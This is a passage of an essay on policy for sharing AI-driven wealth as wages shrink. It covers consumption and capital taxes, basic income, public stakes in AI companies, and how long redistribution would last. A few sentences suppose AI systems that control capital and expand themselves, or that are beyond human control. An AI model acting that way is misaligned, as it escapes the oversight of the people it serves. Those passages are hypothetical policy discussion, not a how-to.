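Corporate tax at today's rates would not replace the revenue the government collects from labour either. Price and Suresh find that the rate would have to roughly double to do so. If competition forced AI companies to sell at cost, they would have little profit to tax, whatever the rate.

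### Taxing what people spend

Korinek and Lockwood expect consumption taxes to become the main source of revenue as wages shrink. Owners pay these taxes whenever they spend, wherever the money came from, and a constant rate does not discourage saving. An owner with $100 can spend it now or invest it at 10% a year and have $259 after ten years. With a 50% sales tax, she can buy $67 of goods now or $173 later, so waiting still gets her 2.6 times as much. If the government instead takes a third of her investment income each year, she can buy $100 of goods now or $191 later, so she has less reason to wait.

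Korinek and Lockwood roughly estimate that a consumption tax of about 37.5% could replace all American taxes. If the government paid the money out equally, the tax would redistribute a lot. Someone who spent $20,000 a year would pay $7,500 and someone who spent $1m would pay $375,000, but both would receive the same payment.

High rates would encourage people to evade the tax, or to do things for themselves that they would rather pay for. An owner who reinvests almost everything would also pay little tax until she spends the money, and in the meantime she can own more of the economy each year, along with whatever political influence that brings. Most rich countries could raise their existing value-added tax, but the United States has no national one.

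Korinek and Lockwood also consider a later stage, in which AI systems control much of the capital and use the income to expand themselves. Taxes on human spending would then miss most of the economy. They compare taxing these systems to harvesting a growing forest, where cutting too much now leaves less later. In their simplest model, the best yearly tax on the AI systems' capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at about 4%. The best tax rises to about 11% if capital earns 20% and people are more eager to enjoy the gains early. The model assumes that people could still make such systems pay the tax, which Mowshowitz doubts.

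### Taxing owners

A tax on capital income is meant to collect money as owners earn it, but an American founder whose shares rise from $1m to $1bn owes no income tax on the gain until she sells. If she borrows against the shares and leaves them to her children, they can sell for $1bn and owe no income tax on that gain. Dynan and colleagues cite a proposal by Zachary Liscow, a law professor at Yale, to end this exemption for heirs and raise the top rates of personal and corporate income tax. These changes need no new kind of tax, although higher rates on ordinary investment returns would discourage some saving.

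A wealth tax takes a percentage of what people own, whether or not they sell. A 2% tax takes half of the return from an asset that earns 4%, but a tenth of the return from one that earns 20%. The same rate would therefore take a smaller share of returns if AI made capital much more profitable. It is unclear whether the US constitution allows a federal wealth tax. The economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman have backed a proposal for California to take 5% of billionaires' wealth over five years. They draw on an estimate that these billionaires paid only 0.2% of their wealth a year in individual income tax.

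Economists like taxes on rent best, because rent is by definition income above what the owner would have accepted to do the same thing. Korinek and Lockwood give land, radio spectrum and unique datasets as examples. The profits of a successful AI company are harder to classify. Suppose ten developers each spend $10bn on a new kind of AI. Nine fail, and the tenth earns $120bn. Together they spent $100bn and earned $120bn, and the $20bn profit may be no more than a fair reward for the risk. A government that looked only at the winner would see a windfall of $110bn, and if it took most of that, developers would have little reason to try again. It could avoid this by refunding the same share of the failed developers' losses, but voters might object to giving them public money.

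### Whether capital would leave

Trammell and Patel want a global tax on capital because of capital flight. The economist Spencer Bastani agrees that large increases in capital taxes would need worldwide coordination but doubts it will happen, according to Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI*. The tax scholar Bret Bogenschneider disagrees, pointing out that high-tax countries have plenty of capital while many low-tax countries have little.

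Bogenschneider is right about today's economy, but investors accept high taxes in Germany partly to get German workers and suppliers, and robot factories would need these much less. Even data centres are easier to move than they seem, because their owners replace the chips every few years and could put the new ones in another country.

Governments could reduce this problem by taxing machine owners in the country where they live, rather than taxing the machines where they are located. The United States already taxes its citizens regardless of where they live or invest. Citizens could still renounce their citizenship, and foreign investors would owe nothing under this rule, so it would work best for a country whose own residents held most of the capital.

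In 2021, more than 130 countries agreed to a minimum tax of 15% on large multinationals' profits, which is the nearest thing to a global capital tax. In January 2026, they agreed to exempt American multinationals from its main rules. That is a poor precedent for a tax on AI, because most of the leading AI companies are American.

### Taxing compute and AI use

It matters a great deal who pays a tax on AI, even if such a tax sounds simpler than one on all capital. A drug company may be able to design a medicine with either $1m of AI or $1.2m of laboratory work. A 30% tax would raise the price of the AI to $1.3m, so the company would save money by choosing the laboratory. Designing the medicine would then use $200,000 more in resources, and the government would collect no AI tax from the work.

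Korinek and Lockwood would therefore use ordinary sales taxes to tax AI when households buy it, and exempt businesses as long as people do most of the consuming. Any country can tax its own residents' AI subscriptions this way, even if it has no AI companies. But taxes aimed only at foreign technology companies risk retaliation from those companies' governments. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

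AI-specific taxes would not raise much yet. A 10% tax on Anthropic's sales, at their third-quarter rate, would raise about $6.7bn a year, or $20 per American. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, says the tax base is too small and would shrink too quickly when taxed. Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* also argues that such taxes would raise too little, and recommends taxing capital income in general. If AI sales keep growing as they have, that will weaken the objection about size but not the objection to taxing business use.

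OpenAI has suggested levies on companies that cut costs by replacing people, according to *OpenAI unveils New Deal blueprint for superintelligence*. Such a levy would be hard to apply fairly. An insurer that dismissed 500 assessors would pay it, but a new rival that had used AI from the start would not, because it had replaced nobody.

Taxing AI companies has support in both American parties. Michel (2026), in *The AI Tax Movement Is Built on a Myth*, notes that Trump wants these companies to give "something back to the public" and that the Republican senator Josh Hawley is open to a tax. Michel thinks taxing AI would hurt the workers it is supposed to help.

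### Paying everyone an income

A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work. Paying $1,000 a month to each of about 270 million American adults would cost $3.2 trillion a year, or roughly a tenth of GDP. A consumption tax of about 15%, on top of existing taxes, could pay for it if people didn't evade the tax or spend less. Dynan and colleagues estimate that a larger scheme, paying $15,000 a year to every person including children, would cost over $5 trillion. That is nearly as much as the federal government spends on everything except defence and interest.

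These figures overstate the burden while most people have jobs, because many households would pay about as much extra tax as they received. The figures would be closer to the real burden if few people had wages, though a larger economy would make that burden easier to bear. If output doubled, payments of $1,000 a month would cost 5% of GDP.

Replacing existing benefits with a UBI would save money, but it could hurt the people who now rely on them. Dynan and colleagues cite research finding that a UBI would move spending towards middle-income households and towards people who are not old, disabled or raising children.

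The best evidence on how people respond to $1,000 a month comes from a trial by OpenResearch, a non-profit that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, helped to fund. It paid that amount for three years to 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois, while a comparison group of 2,000 received $50 a month. In the first results, from 2024, recipients were two percentage points less likely than the comparison group to have a job and worked about 1.3 hours less a week. Their yearly income, not counting the payments, was about $1,500 lower. They spent more on food, rent and helping relatives. They were less stressed and had better mental health in the first year, but these effects then faded.

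So recipients neither stopped working nor found much better jobs. But they knew the money would end after three years, and they lived in an economy with plenty of work. The trial is fairly good evidence of what $12,000 a year does for people now, but not of how a country would fare if most adults had no prospect of a job. In that case, as Dynan and colleagues point out, governments might not mind if payments led people to work less.

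In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes starting with measures to slow job losses, including tax breaks for employers who keep their staff and wage insurance, which tops up people's pay when they have to take a lower-paid job. He supports a basic income only if demand for labour falls a long way and stays down, and would pay for it by taxing the companies concerned or raising capital gains tax. He expects fast growth to supply the tax base, but it will do so only if governments tax capital heavily enough.

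Many people would rather have a job than a payment. Dynan and colleagues cite a survey of 12,000 Americans in which 39% thought the best way to support people in a world without ordinary jobs was to guarantee them paid public work, while 31% chose a universal payment. Dynan and colleagues suggest that this work could include caring for children and older people, which needs little equipment and which many families could not otherwise afford. Public jobs would depend on the government's budget as much as payments would.

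### Pledging profits before they exist

In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues propose that AI companies sign a commitment to give away part of their profits if those profits ever become enormous. A company might promise half of any annual profit above 1% of world output, which is about $1.2 trillion. If it made $2 trillion in a year, it would owe $400 billion, or nearly $50 for every person on earth.

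A promise to share very large profits costs a company little today because it will probably never make that much. Shareholders who would fight a tax might accept the promise for the goodwill it brings, and it would barely affect ordinary investment. The money could also go to people in any country, which no national tax guarantees.

The clause would be hard to enforce. A company that earned more than 1% of world output would have a strong motive to escape the contract and excellent lawyers to help it do so, perhaps by moving its profits to a subsidiary that had never signed. Signing is also voluntary, and a company might worry that signing alone would put it at a disadvantage. Korinek and Lockwood list such pledges among the steps to take before labour's share of income collapses.

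### Public stakes in AI companies

A public wealth fund owns assets on behalf of citizens. American interest in one predates the argument about AI. In February 2025, Trump ordered officials to plan a national fund, without mentioning AI. Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* that his administration later took stakes in steel, rare earth and chip companies, but that a president cannot create a formal fund by executive order.

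On 6 April 2026, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, including people who own no shares. The proposal appeared in a policy paper called "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age", which also covered electricity grids and fast-acting safety nets (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era*). By June, OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) had drawn more than 400 responses. In July, the Financial Times reported that Altman was suggesting that leading AI companies each give 5% of their equity to the government (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*).

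Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, published on 18 June, would give the public ten times as much, or half of every large AI company. Sanders's office values the stake at $7 trillion in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The payments below assume 340 million people and an annual payout of either 4% of the fund's value or the 5% in the bill.

| Public stake | Value | Yearly payment at 4% | Yearly payment at 5% |
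|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $7 trillion | $820 | $1,030 |
| 5% | $700bn | $82 | $103 |
| 1% | $140bn | $16 | $21 |

At a 4% annual payout, even the 50% stake would provide less in a year than one month of the basic income above. To cover that basic income in full, the fund would have to be worth about $81 trillion, nearly twelve times the estimate. It could reach that value if AI companies came to earn most of the economy's profits. A stake therefore works more like insurance than a replacement for wages today, because it pays well only if AI companies do well.

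### How the Sanders bill would work

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* covers companies that take in more than $200m a year from AI data centres, AI computing equipment, advanced robots or large AI models. A company with a billion shares would issue another billion and give them to the Treasury. Existing shareholders would keep their shares but own half as much of the company. Companies with other businesses, such as Google and Amazon, would have 90 days to split off their AI operations.

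Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but the bill also applies to shares that a company issues later, including those it gives to staff. The company would have to give the fund one share for every new share it sold. Suppose a company worth $100bn, half owned by the fund, sells $10bn of shares to build a data centre worth $10bn. The fund's half is now worth $55bn and the new investors hold $10bn, which leaves the original private owners with $45bn instead of $50bn. They would break even only if the data centre were worth $20bn, twice what it cost. Companies could avoid this by borrowing or spending their profits, but young companies usually have few profits and can't borrow much.

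The promised payments may also be hard to fund. The bill forbids any payout that would require the fund to sell shares, so the cash would have to come mostly from dividends. To give the fund $350bn a year, the companies would have to pay their shareholders $700bn in total. Fast-growing companies usually reinvest their money instead, and Anthropic's adjusted operating profit in the third quarter of 2026 was less than $2bn. Congress would also have to approve the spending, because the bill does not make the payments automatic.

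Sanders's office says that if AI companies lost value, the companies would bear the losses rather than the government. The government would not lose any money it had invested, but the payments would shrink.

The bill would give the public voting power as well as income. The president would appoint a seven-member commission from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, and the commission would vote the fund's shares and choose directors. The directors could put public safety or workers' welfare ahead of profit. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block a decision but would need the support of some private shareholders to pass one.

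According to The Center Square, critics say the bill would push AI companies abroad. To prevent this, the bill would treat a foreign company that takes over an American AI company as American if the old shareholders keep most of it, or if its managers and much of its business stay in the United States. That would make it hard for existing companies to leave on paper, but founders could still start new ones in other countries. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, whom Leddy quotes, shares Zuckerman's worry about a government regulating companies it partly owns. He also notes that Norway and Alaska built their funds from resources their governments already owned or controlled. The bill's answer is that AI companies built their models on humanity's collective knowledge, which is an argument about fairness rather than existing property rights.

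Sanders's bill had no number when he published it (Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026), and it has not become law. A smaller public stake of the kind Altman suggested has not become law either.

### Giving shares to people directly

A government could give each person an account instead of creating one large fund. Dynan and colleagues describe two extremes. At one, people receive claims on a public fund that they cannot sell, and the government still makes all the decisions. At the other, people own and fully control shares in an index fund, but many might sell early or invest badly, and the shares could end up with the people who already own most of them. Amodei mentions universal capital accounts as an alternative to a basic income.

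Dynan and colleagues think giving the public shares in companies has a practical advantage over taxing profits. Companies work hard to avoid tax, mostly so that they can pay their shareholders more. If the public owns shares, it benefits from that effort too. But owning shares only in listed companies would leave out the gains of private ones, and a fund that bought into private companies would be harder to run and would sometimes lose money on them.

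### Bargaining over data and machines

Workers can also try to win a share of the gains themselves. In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?*, Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues (2018) suggest that people who supply data for AI should organise and bargain over its price. One person's emails are worth almost nothing to a developer, but a union of all radiologists might get a good price for recordings of their work.

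The radiologists' bargaining position would be strongest before AI learned their job. Afterwards, a developer would need few new recordings and could copy what the model had learned as often as it liked. Developers can also look for data elsewhere or have AI generate it. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5bn, about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit by authors over pirated copies. The judge had already ruled that training on books the company had bought was legal, so the authors' leverage came from the piracy, not from Anthropic's need for their books.

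Unions have had more success limiting how employers use machines. American screenwriters struck for 148 days in 2023 and won a rule that bars studios from making them use AI. Dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts struck for three days in October 2024. Their six-year contract raises pay by 62%, bans fully automated equipment and requires ports to add jobs when they bring in certain new machines.

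These are real gains, but a port that could run without dockworkers would have little reason to sign the next contract. The contracts also protect members but not young people who never get hired, and customers pay some of the cost. Workers who still have leverage might do better to bargain for shares as well as limits on machines, since shares would keep paying them after their jobs are gone.

### Revenue, investment, reach and control

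The main proposals differ most in who would control the machines afterwards.

| Proposal | Money | Effect on investment | Who could benefit | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption tax | Large | Small | Residents of any country that adopts it | Stays with owners |
| Capital or wealth tax | Large if capital stays | Discourages saving and may drive capital abroad | Residents, or everyone under a global agreement | Stays with owners, who gain less from it |
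| Tax on AI use | Small for now | Harmful if businesses pay it | Residents of any country that adopts it | Stays with owners |
| Windfall Clause | Nothing unless profits are enormous | Very small | Anyone the companies choose | Stays with owners |
| 5% public stake | $28bn a year at 4% | Modest | Residents of the AI companies' home country | A few votes for the government |
| Sanders's 50% stake | $280bn a year at 4% | Large, especially for companies that need to sell shares | Americans | Half the votes, through a commission |
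| Union contracts | Varies | Slows some automation | Members | Some say over how employers use machines |

A basic income is a way of spending the money rather than raising it, so any of the taxes or funds could help pay for one. It lets people choose what to buy but gives them no say in what AI companies do.

If the only worry is that people will have too little money, a consumption tax looks like the strongest proposal. It could raise a lot without discouraging investment, and it would work even in a country with no AI industry. Trammell and Patel, whom Dynan and colleagues quote, worry more about power, and think people will keep it only if they own the capital. Few of the proposals would protect that power. A 5% stake in Anthropic would bring little influence, because the company's founders hold 50.1% of the vote. Sanders's fund would have real power, but ordinary people could use it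 only through politicians, because the president and congressional leaders would choose the commissioners. Individual accounts would spread ownership more widely, but millions of small shareholders would find it hard to act together.

Dynan and colleagues suggest that a government either start buying small amounts of shares now or pass a law that makes the purchases begin automatically if capital's share of income rises above a set level. Waiting for better evidence would let the government choose its policy more carefully, but by the time it was certain that nearly all the gains were going to owners, the owners might be powerful enough to block any attempt to share the gains.

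## Whether redistribution would last

Every scheme for sharing the gains depends on somebody continuing to pay. Extending the vote helped to solve this commitment problem in nineteenth-century Britain, but general AI would make it harder to solve, because people would be relying on a promise of payment just as they lost the means to enforce it.

### When rulers would stop paying

Suppose those in power care only about their own wealth. They keep paying as long as

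C < p × L,

where C is the yearly cost of the payments, p is the added chance of effective resistance if the payments stop, and L is what that resistance would cost those in power.

In a hypothetical country, the government pays each of ten million adults $12,000 a year, or $120bn in total. Effective resistance, such as a long general strike or an uprising, would cost those in power $1 trillion.

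| Chance of effective resistance | Expected loss from stopping | Cost of paying | Do they keep paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $300bn | $120bn | Yes |
| 15% | $150bn | $120bn | Yes |
| 12% | $120bn | $120bn | No preference |
| 5% | $50bn | $120bn | No |

At 5%, they might offer a smaller payment instead of nothing, but it would not be worth it to them to pay more than $5,000 a person. They could also cut the payment gradually. A 5% cut saves $6bn, so they gain from it if it raises the chance of resistance by less than 0.6 percentage points.

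Economic growth would help sustain the payments by giving those in power more to lose. If they had $10 trillion to lose, a 1.2% chance of resistance would be enough to keep the original payments going. But machine police could reduce the chance to less than 1.2%.

The condition leaves out several things that keep governments paying. Officials may continue because the law requires it, out of habit or because they think it wrong to stop. Elections let people punish a cut without risking their lives. Members of an elite also compete for support. During Iran's 2009 presidential campaign, the challenger Mehdi Karroubi promised everyone 500,000 rials. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, who stayed in office, began paying almost as much the next year, according to the news outlet Iran International.

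### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. The formula in state law takes 21% of the fund's total income over five years and pays out half of that, which is about half of an average year's income.

In 2016, when Alaska was short of money, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the $1.36bn that legislators had approved for dividends from the state's Permanent Fund, so each recipient got $1,022. One state senator and two former legislators sued, but the Alaska Supreme Court upheld the veto in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (Winfree, 2017). The state constitution protects the fund's principal, but legislators must approve any spending of its income each year, and the governor can veto it.

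Politicians have set the amount ever since. Alaskans got $1,000 each in 2025, when the old formula would have given them about $3,800 (Bohrer, 2025, *Alaskans get money every year from the state's oil wealth fund*). The 2026 payment is $1,200, including $200 that legislators added for energy costs after the Iran war raised the state's oil revenue (Sabbatini, 2026, *Payment of $1,200 PFDs begins Oct. 1*).

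Alaskans had not lost their jobs or votes, so a loss of leverage cannot explain the dividend cut. Paying the full formula dividend in 2025 would have cost about $1.7bn more, which exceeds the $1.4bn cost of the state's whole education department. Many voters wanted both the dividend and the schools. Alaska has no state income tax, and the lower dividend cost a cannery worker the same $2,800 as a surgeon.

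Voters seem to have some success in defending the dividend at elections. Brooks (2025), in *Alaska's 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000*, reports that legislators have approved larger dividends in election years since 2020. The size of the payment has been a dominant issue in every legislative session since 2016, according to the Juneau Empire's *This year's Permanent Fund dividend is $1,702*. But only a constitutional amendment could protect the payment from future legislators and governors.

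### Norway's spending rule

Norway limits how much of its oil fund the government spends, and successive governments have mostly respected the limit. The guideline is about 3% of the fund's value a year, which the International Monetary Fund describes as the fund's expected long-term return after inflation. The limit was previously 4%, but governments rarely spent more than 3% even then, according to The Nordic Page's *New Record in Oil Money Spending in Norway* (2016).

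The government's proposed budget for 2027 would spend 608.4bn kroner, or 2.7% of the fund (Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år*, 2026). In November, a deal between parties added 7.4bn kroner, raising the share by only about 0.03 percentage points (Teknisk Ukeblad's *Budsjettavtalen*, 2026).

The rule is a political guideline that courts do not enforce. Opposition parties and newspapers can defend it because the government publishes the percentage, which lets everyone see when a budget exceeds the limit. The fund also pays for about a quarter of government spending, so nearly all Norwegians have a reason to care what happens to it.

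Rising markets have made the rule easier to keep. In 2024, the fund grew from about 400% to 490% of mainland GDP, which leaves out oil and shipping, so ministers could spend much more without taking a larger percentage of the fund. The rule would be harder to keep if share prices fell for a long time.

The rule also addresses a different danger from the one general AI would create. It stops today's voters from using up money meant for later generations, but it does not guarantee anyone a payment. A government that no longer needed its citizens could follow the rule and spend the 3% on itself.

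### Iran's cash payments

In December 2010, Iran's government sharply raised the price of energy and bread, which it had long kept low, and began paying nearly everyone 455,000 rials a month to compensate. It never increased the amount. Tajmazinani (2024), in *Challenges for Food Subsidy Reform*, puts the payment's value at about $45 at the start, $13 in 2015 and $1 in February 2023. These dollar figures slightly overstate the loss, because the rial fell faster than prices rose inside Iran. But his estimates of local purchasing power imply that the payment had lost about 95% of its value by 2022.

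Sanctions caused part of the inflation, and the scheme made it worse. Nikou and Glenn wrote for the United States Institute of Peace in 2015 that the payments cost a third more than the higher prices brought in. The government printed money to cover the gap.

Iranians had defended cheap goods more successfully than they defended the cash payment. Riots in the early 1990s forced one president to shelve subsidy cuts, and people attacked petrol stations when another announced rationing in 2007. A sudden price rise angers everyone at once, while inflation erodes a cash payment gradually, so people have no obvious moment to resist. Parliament could have protected the payment by making it rise with prices. Instead, it suspended further price increases in 2012 and later reduced the total the government could hand out.

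Fear of unrest may still lead rulers to make payments. In January 2026, amid protests over the economy, Iran's government offered everyone about $7 a month in shopping credit for four months (The News' *Iranians to receive monthly payment amid economic woes, protests*). Many Iranians called it an insult or a bribe (Annahar's *Iran announces $7 monthly payment amid protests over economic crisis*). The short duration fits the condition, which predicts temporary payments from rulers who expect the danger to pass. But the government was also short of money, so it may have been unable to offer more.

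### Shares that people own themselves

Governor Walker halved Alaska's dividend with one veto. If people instead held shares in their own names, a government would have to take the shares from millions of owners. Many would sue, and other investors would worry that their property was next.

The best objection is that people would sell their shares. Someone with no wages might own AI shares worth $20,000 that pay $800 a year. If she falls behind on her rent, selling them is sensible, but if millions of people do the same, the shares end up with the rich. Drago and Laine warn in *The Intelligence Curse* that a rapid economic transition can have this result. In Russia in the 1990s, a few oligarchs quickly acquired much of the country's wealth. Vladimir Putin later freed himself from their influence, so even great wealth may not protect its owner from a ruler.

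A law could ban people from selling their shares and let them spend only the dividends. Some public body would then have to enforce the ban, and whoever controlled it might change the terms. Companies could also stop paying dividends if their founders held most of the votes.

### Constitutional protection

Drago and Laine suggest that constitutions could require governments to meet people's basic needs. Alaska's experience gives this some support. The state's constitution protects the principal of its Permanent Fund but not the dividend paid from it, and the principal has lasted better.

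A constitutional right to a fixed 455,000 rials a month would not have helped Iranians much, because inflation would still have eroded its value. A guarantee would therefore have to rise with prices. If it rose with the size of the economy instead, people would also share in the growth.

Even a carefully written guarantee would depend on officials to carry out judges' rulings. A ruler with loyal machine police could ignore the judges or replace them. The guarantee could also prevent later voters from moving money to something more urgent. Alaska's legislators made that kind of change when they put schools ahead of the dividend.

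### Agreeing while workers still have leverage

Workers could probably get better terms now than after AI has replaced them. But if the people in the invented country bargain when the chance of effective resistance is 30%, they may still be collecting their payments when it has fallen to 5%. An early agreement is no harder to break than a later one unless courts or voters can still punish whoever breaks it. It is therefore most useful if it immediately transfers something that is hard to take back, such as voting shares or board seats.

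Hall's objection to the AI companies' proposals also applies here because the people who would need the agreement have not yet organised to demand one. In an April 2026 poll cited in *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, at most 1% of Americans named AI as the country's most important issue. Hall instead proposes profit-sharing that begins only if unemployment rises far enough. This proposal draws on Douglass North and Barry Weingast's argument that institutions built in calm times can bind politicians in turbulent ones.

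Such a trigger needs a measurement that neither side can manipulate. Companies would have reason to blame job losses on interest rates, and a government that wanted to avoid paying could change its definition of unemployment.

### Spreading AI widely

Drago and Laine think institutions alone "won't be stable", because the incentive to neglect people would remain. They therefore want people to stay useful for as long as possible. Their plan, "avert, diffuse, democratize", combines protection against catastrophes, wide access to AI and stronger democracies.

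The plan would first encourage tools that help workers instead of replacing them, along with cheap open models that small firms could train on their own knowledge. These measures are meant to give many people extra years to acquire part of the AI economy. Later, each person would have AI agents that followed her judgement and earned her an income, which the state would tax as hers. The plan would also ban AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards.

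Wide access could increase misuse. A model that helps a small drug company might also help a terrorist design a pathogen, and nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. Drago and Laine would respond by strengthening defences. They want companies that make DNA to check their customers and orders, cities to monitor sewage for new diseases, and programmers to use AI to rewrite insecure software. They prefer this to confining AI to a few laboratories or one government project, which would give a small group the power they fear. But this works only if the defences are ready before the dangerous models are.

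Access might also bring people less income than they hope. If everybody's agent can assess insurance claims, competition will push the price of that work down to the cost of computing. An agent's owner would then earn little unless she had a lot of compute or knew something others did not. Drago and Laine expect local knowledge and personal taste to remain valuable, but general AI could probably learn much of what makes them useful.

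In 2025, Drago and Laine thought that people had at least a few years before AI could replace them. AI has since become far better at freelance projects, so people may have less time. Drago and Laine accept that helping workers keep up is not an "infinitely durable fix". On the forum LessWrong, a reader of their essays raised the more basic objection that AI able to automate the whole economy might already be beyond human control, in which case nobody could guarantee an income.

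### Overseeing those who control AI

To strengthen democracy, Drago and Laine propose stricter rules on campaign money and corruption, and AI tools that show which companies lobbied for a law. They also want faster courts and legislatures, since a government using AI could act long before a judge heard the case.

The best objection follows from the argument itself: as rulers need people less, they have more to gain from escaping oversight. Better information alone would not stop them, because voters who discover corruption still need prosecutors and police to act on it. Oversight would be stronger if particular people had the power to refuse, for example if human officers had to approve any use of force by machines. Those officers would also have to be hard for a ruler to replace.

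### Protecting income or leverage

A useful test of each design is what people could do if the payments stopped.

| Design | What people could do | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Individually owned shares | Sue, or live on whatever they had saved | Income, while courts protect property |
| Constitutional guarantee | Sue | Income, while officials obey judges |
| Early agreement | Use whatever powers it gave them | Income if it only promises money, leverage if it transfers control |
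| Wide access to AI | Withhold their work or earn a living independently | Leverage, while they have something others need |
| Democratic oversight | Remove the government, with help from officials who refuse illegal orders | Leverage, while people hold the important posts |

Income can support people's bargaining power for a time, because those who can pay their rent find it easier to organise and hire lawyers. But it would not make a government need them. If workers had only one chance to bargain, they would do better to accept a smaller payment with lasting control over the police, courts and AI companies than a larger payment without it. With that control, they could vote themselves a larger payment later.
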